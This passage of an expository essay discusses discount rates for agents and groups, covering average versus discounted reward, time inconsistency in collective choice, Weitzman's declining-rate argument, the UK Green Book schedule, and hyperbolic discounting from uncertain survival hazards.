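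If γ is only a mathematical convenience, this is a good reason to drop it. But a designer who chose γ = 0.5 to keep the agent short-sighted would conclude the opposite, because averaging over situations in this way removes that safeguard.

Later work supports the practical part of the argument. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example in which the best policy earns an average of 7 units per step. At γ = 0.99, this adds 700 to the value of every situation, which makes the much smaller differences between actions harder to learn. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats the objection that designers cannot easily estimate the critical γ, because it depends on features of the environment the agent has not yet learned.

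Dewanto and Gallagher also favour average reward, but mainly for problems in which the agent keeps returning to every situation. If a task ends and gives no reward afterward, every policy has a long-run average of zero, so success and failure score the same. They suggest treating such a task as if it restarts forever. This works for a game that an agent plays repeatedly, but not for an irreversible accident. Hutter makes the same point about the real world with the example of losing an arm.

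### When the two criteria agree

Hutter asks when discounted and average reward agree in any environment, including those with irreversible events. He assumes that rewards are bounded and weights them by date, using weights that never increase and have a finite sum. At each step, he divides the discounted value of the remaining rewards by the sum of the remaining weights, which gives a weighted average of future reward. He proves that if this weighted average has a limit as the agent ages, and the ordinary long-run average reward has one too, the limits are equal.

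Either limit may fail to exist. If rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the long-run average is 0.5, but at γ = 0.99 the weighted average alternates forever between about 0.5025 and 0.4975. The weighted average varies much more if the runs of 1s and 0s keep getting longer, as in 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, …. The long-run average is still 0.5, but an exponential agent's weighted average swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because the runs eventually become longer than its horizon. With weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) for step k, the agent's horizon grows with its age to cover more and more runs, so its weighted average settles at 0.5.

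The long-run average can also fail to have a limit. If rewards alternate between runs of 0s and runs of 1s, and each run is twice as long as the one before, the average swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Discounting with weights that fall even more slowly, in proportion to 1/(k(ln k)²), still gives a limit of 0.5. Hutter shows that the dividing line is a horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age. With such a horizon, the average and the discounted value either both have limits or both lack them.

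Hutter's theorem concerns how well an agent eventually does, not how it weighs its first steps against later ones. If step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), the first step has half of the total weight, but a loss there affects neither limit.

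## What if people disagree, or are unsure, about the discount rate?

An agent that acts for a family, a company or a country serves people with different discount rates. Suppose half the members of a group discount by 1% a year and the other half by 5%, so their discount factors are 0.99 and 0.95. If the agent averages their weights, a reward t years away has a weight of

(0.99ᵗ + 0.95ᵗ)/2

This average falls by 3% in the first year, but more slowly after that.

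| Delay (years) | Impatient half's share of the group's weight | Group's discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 25 | 26% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 11% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The rate declines because the impatient half give distant rewards too little weight to add much to the average. The group gives a reward 100 years away a weight of 0.19, about four times the weight it would have at a constant 3% rate.

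A group can be time-inconsistent even when each of its members is time-consistent. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) gives the example of Constantine, with a discount factor of 0.5 per day, and Patience, with 0.8, who choose jointly by adding up their discounted values. Receiving 10 units each today is worth 20 in total and receiving 15 each tomorrow is worth 19.5, so they take the 10. If both rewards come a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. But the next day they face the original choice again and take the 10.

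In a large group whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight given to a reward t steps away is 1/(1 + t), which is the hyperbolic formula. Jackson and Yariv suggest that conflicting motives within one person could produce hyperbolic discounting in the same way.

### Can a group avoid inconsistency?

Jackson and Yariv prove that the problem extends beyond averages. They consider every rule that combines the members' preferences into one well-behaved utility function and respects unanimity, so that the group prefers an option whenever all its members do. If the members' discount factors differ, such a rule can be time-consistent in their sense only if it follows only one member's preferences. By Koopmans's theorem, this kind of consistency requires a constant discount factor. When members get the same satisfaction from each reward, a rule that adds up weighted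 rewards and respects unanimity must be a weighted sum of the members' values, and a sum of different exponentials never has a constant discount factor.

Voting has a different flaw. Suppose three people with discount factors of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 vote on three options:

| Option | Value at γ = 0.5 | Value at γ = 0.7 | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 after one step | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| B: 140 after two steps | 35 | 68.6 | 113.4 |
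| C: 34 now and 70 after two steps | 51.5 | 68.3 | 90.7 |

A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A, so the outcome depends on the order of the votes. Jackson and Yariv show that such cycles arise under every voting rule that respects unanimity and has no dictator, unless the options are severely restricted.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that the theorem about utility functions defines consistency too strictly. Its definition combines stationarity with time invariance, the requirement that the group rank future rewards by the same formula at every date. A group that gives up time invariance can be consistent without a dictator. At date τ, it has to multiply each member's original influence by that member's discount factor raised to the power τ. On the second day, Constantine's influence is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. The 10 units are worth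 13 and the 15 units 13.35, the same as the day before, so the couple wait as planned.

The group's weights now depend on the date, which makes the starting date special. In the group with rates of 1% and 5%, the impatient half have only 1.6% of the influence after a century. If the group then dissolved and formed again with the same members, the two halves would again have equal influence, and the group's rate would return to 3%.

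Millner and Heal defend a special starting date with a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Suppose each receives £100,000 and earns no interest, and that Ada spends a fifth of her remaining money each year while Bertha spends a fiftieth. At 70, Ada has about £10,700 and Bertha £81,700. A time-invariant planner who again wants equal shares would move about £35,500 from Bertha to Ada. Most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her money. On this view, treating people equally means counting each person's whole life from the date of the bequest, and an impatient person's influence shrinks over time because they cared most about the early years.

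Some evidence suggests that households behave this way. According to Millner and Heal, a 2014 study by Adams and colleagues rejected a model in which couples' preferences are both consistent and time-invariant, but found considerable support for one in which each partner's influence changes as the formula requires. Jackson and Yariv's own experiments seem to conflict with this. Three quarters of the people who chose for a group favoured early rewards more strongly when those rewards were immediate, and fewer than 2% met Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency. But participants never revisited an earlier choice, so Millner and Heal argue that the results show a lack of stationarity rather than broken plans.

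### Weitzman's argument and the dispute about it

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that uncertainty about future interest rates also justifies a declining discount rate. Suppose the interest rate will be either 1% forever or 5% forever, with equal chances, and a project costs $1 now and pays $10 in 100 years. The payment is worth $3.70 today at 1% and 8 cents at 5%. The average is $1.89, so the project seems worthwhile. The 5% case contributes almost nothing to this average, and as the delay grows, the discount rate implied by the average falls toward the lowest possible rate, which here is 1%.

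Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that a similar calculation gives the opposite answer. The dollar would grow to either $2.70 or $131.50 if it were invested at interest for 100 years. The average is $67.10, far more than the project's $10. With this method, the discount rate rises with the delay and approaches the highest possible rate.

Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in 2010. Both calculations treat a dollar as equally valuable in the two cases, but people will be much richer if the interest rate is 5%. Suppose they start equally rich, their wealth then grows in line with the interest rate, and a dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich. After 100 years, people in the 5% case are 48.6 times richer than in the 1% case, so the $131.50 does only as much good there as $2.70 does in the 1% case. By the same measure, the project's $10 does as much good as $10 in the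 1% case and 21 cents in the 5% case, an average of $5.10. The project therefore does 1.89 times as much good as the investment, which agrees with Weitzman's original answer.

The argument also requires that the unknown rate persists from year to year. If the rate were redrawn each year, with 1% and 5% equally likely, the expected weight would fall by about 3% every year and the effective discount rate would never decline.

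In 2001 Weitzman applied the idea to the discount rates recommended by 2,160 economists, which averaged about 4% with a standard deviation of about 3%. He fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible bell-like curve for positive numbers, to these rates and averaged the resulting discount weights. The resulting rate starts at 4% and falls to 1.9% after 50 years and 1.2% after 100.

Critics asked whether the economists disagreed about facts or values. If they were forecasting the same future interest rate, their errors would partly cancel out, so the true uncertainty would be smaller than the spread of their opinions and the discount rate should decline less. If they disagreed about how much later welfare matters, no future interest rate would prove any of them right. Their average would be a compromise between values, with the inconsistency that Jackson and Yariv describe.

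### A government schedule

The Green Book, the UK government's manual for judging public projects, has used declining discount rates since 2003. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance issued with the manual in February, justifies the decline by citing uncertainty about the future values of the terms in the Ramsey rule. In June, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, recommended lower rates and a slightly smaller decline.

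| Years ahead | February 2026 guidance | Freeman and Groom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 31 to 75 | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 76 to 125 | 2.5% | 2.25% |
| Present value of £1 million in 100 years | £50,800 | £77,800 |

Euronext later reported that the Treasury would cut the 3.5% rate to 3% and publish the details with its October budget.

Freeman and Groom looked for evidence in British consumption data from 1830 to 2025 that the discount rate should decline over longer horizons. Ordinary ups and downs in growth were too small and brief to produce much of a decline. The rate declined strongly only when they allowed for the possibility that growth will settle into a different long-term pattern. They also warn that small errors in the rate compound over time, and recommend a separate welfare analysis for effects more than about 125 years away.

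Because the Green Book counts years from the date of each appraisal, its weights are delay-based, and officials who follow it can reverse their own plans. Suppose they plan to spend £100 million in 40 years for a benefit of £190 million 20 years later. Under the February guidance, the benefit has to exceed £181 million, so the plan passes. If officials apply the same guidance again when the money is due, the 3.5% rate applies and the benefit has to exceed £199 million, so they cancel. Cancelling would be reasonable if they had since learned that growth was unexpectedly fast. Without such news, it is an ordinary case of time inconsistency.

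The Treasury handles disagreement about values differently. For projects that last more than 50 years, officials also calculate the result without pure time preference, which raises the present value of £1 million in 100 years from £50,800 to £77,400. They report both figures and explain the difference. Freeman and Groom would drop the second calculation and show the undiscounted benefits in each period, so that ministers can discuss fairness between generations separately.

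### When survival is evidence

Uncertainty about facts doesn't have to make an agent inconsistent, even if its discounting is far from exponential. Suppose an agent values all times equally but faces a constant chance per unit of time, called the hazard, that something will end its future. It discounts exponentially if it knows the hazard. Otherwise, its weight for date t is S(t), the probability of surviving until then, averaged over all the hazards it considers possible.

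Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that this can produce hyperbolic discounting. Let λ be the hazard, so that the chance of surviving to date t is e^(−λt), and suppose the agent's initial beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k. This prior makes low hazards more likely than high ones. The average chance of survival is

S(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) · (1/k)e^(−λ/k) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

where the integral covers all hazards from zero upward.

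But each day the agent survives makes a low hazard more likely, because a high one would probably have ended it already. If it has survived to date a, its weight for a later date t is S(t)/S(a), the probability of reaching t given that it has reached a. (In Mbodji (2026), *Time consistent portfolio strategies for a general utility function*, the weights of an investor with an uncertain time of death likewise depend on both dates.) Since S(a) is the same for every t, dividing by it changes all the remaining weights by the same factor, as consistency requires.

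This changes the outcome of the earlier choice between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31. A person with weights of 1/(1 + 0.2t) planned to wait but then took the $100. An agent facing an unknown hazard can start with the same weights, but by day 30 it has lowered its estimate of the hazard from 20% to about 3% a day, so it values the $110 at $106.90 and waits as planned.

The formula for updating beliefs is the same as Millner and Heal's formula for changing members' influence. If the hazard is equally likely to reduce the agent's chance of survival by 1% or 5% each year, surviving a century lowers the probability of the higher hazard to 1.6%, which is also the impatient half's share of influence by then. The agent's survival is evidence for the lower hazard, but not that the impatient half were wrong to be impatient, so their loss of influence needs a separate justification, such as the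 one about the twins.

The same goes for a designer who is unsure whether pure time preference should be zero or 1.5% a year, because surviving longer than expected is not evidence about which rate is ethically right. The designer can keep the agent consistent by averaging the two sets of discount weights once, from a fixed starting date, but the agent will then act more and more as if the rate were zero.

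### Which priors keep the total finite?

Since the weights 1/(1 + kt) have an infinite sum, an exponential prior leaves the agent's objective unbounded. A gamma prior can fix this. It has a shape α and a scale θ, with a mean of αθ, and gives

S(t) = 1/(1 + θt)^α

Lattimore and Hutter used these weights to make the hyperbolic total finite, which requires α above 1. The exponential prior is the borderline case, α = 1. A higher shape parameter α makes hazards near zero less likely, and those hazards keep distant weights high. Every prior in the table has a mean hazard of 1% a year, and each total is the value of a steady reward, measured in present-year rewards.

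| Belief about the hazard | Weight at 1,000 years | Total at the start | Total after surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 1% | 0.00005 | 100 | 100 |
| Gamma, α = 2 | 0.028 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Gamma, α = 1.1 | 0.079 | 1,100 | 11,100 |
| Exponential, α = 1 | 0.091 | infinite | infinite |

As with other date-based hyperbolic weights, the agent becomes more patient as it ages. With an exponential prior, the half-life of its weights starts at 1/k and grows by one day for every day the agent survives. At k = 0.2 per day, the half-life is 5 days at first and 370 days a year later. If the agent gives any positive probability to a hazard of exactly zero, its weights never fall below that probability, so their sum over an unlimited future is infinite.

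### Acting for many people

An agent that serves a group faces the same difficulty if one member is a temporal impartialist. Suppose 99 people discount at 5% a year and one does not discount at all. The impartialist's weight equals that of the other 99 combined for rewards about 90 years away. The group's total weight, summed over all future years, is infinite. Members who want more say over the distant future could also get it by understating their discount rates.

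There is more than one way to weigh people equally, and the choice affects the group's discount rate from the first day. Suppose one person has a discount factor of 0.99 and another has 0.95. The first person's weights add up to 100 and the second's add up to 20, so a plain average gives the patient person five times as much total weight, a bias that Jackson and Yariv also note. The group's initial rate is 3% under the plain average, but 4.3% if the agent first scales each person's weights to the same total.

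This scaling also keeps the objective bounded. If every member's weights add up to 1, the averaged weights do too, however patient the members are. For discount factors that range evenly from 0 to 1, the average weight is 1/((t + 1)(t + 2)), compared with 1/(1 + t) without scaling. These are Hutter's weights, which also keep the agent's plans consistent if the weights are tied to dates. But the method cannot include an impartialist, whose weights have an infinite total, unless the agent sets a final date.

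The agent can avoid most of these compromises when it manages private goods. It can divide a budget equally at the start and manage each share using its owner's discount factor, much as Millner and Heal's consistent planner gives the twins their shares and leaves. One person's impatience then doesn't affect anyone else's plan. The agent can't divide a flood barrier or a stable climate this way, so it has to choose one set of weights for everyone.

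The choice is harder if the group's membership changes. Ekeland and Lazrak consider a government that adds up the lifetime welfare of everyone living or not yet born. If it discounts at a different rate from its citizens, its weights become a mixture of two exponentials, and its plans are inconsistent because each new government ignores the preferences of people who have died. Millner and Heal show that a planner can stay consistent by giving each person's lifetime welfare a fixed weight, whoever is alive at the time. But they doubt that people now alive would set aside their own views about how much later generations matter, as this would require. If a country had a large oil deposit, for example, they expect that each generation would decide afresh how much to extract, according to its own mixture of selfish and generous citizens. An agent that takes its weights from whoever is alive would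 therefore change its plans as the population changed, even if each citizen's preferences were consistent.
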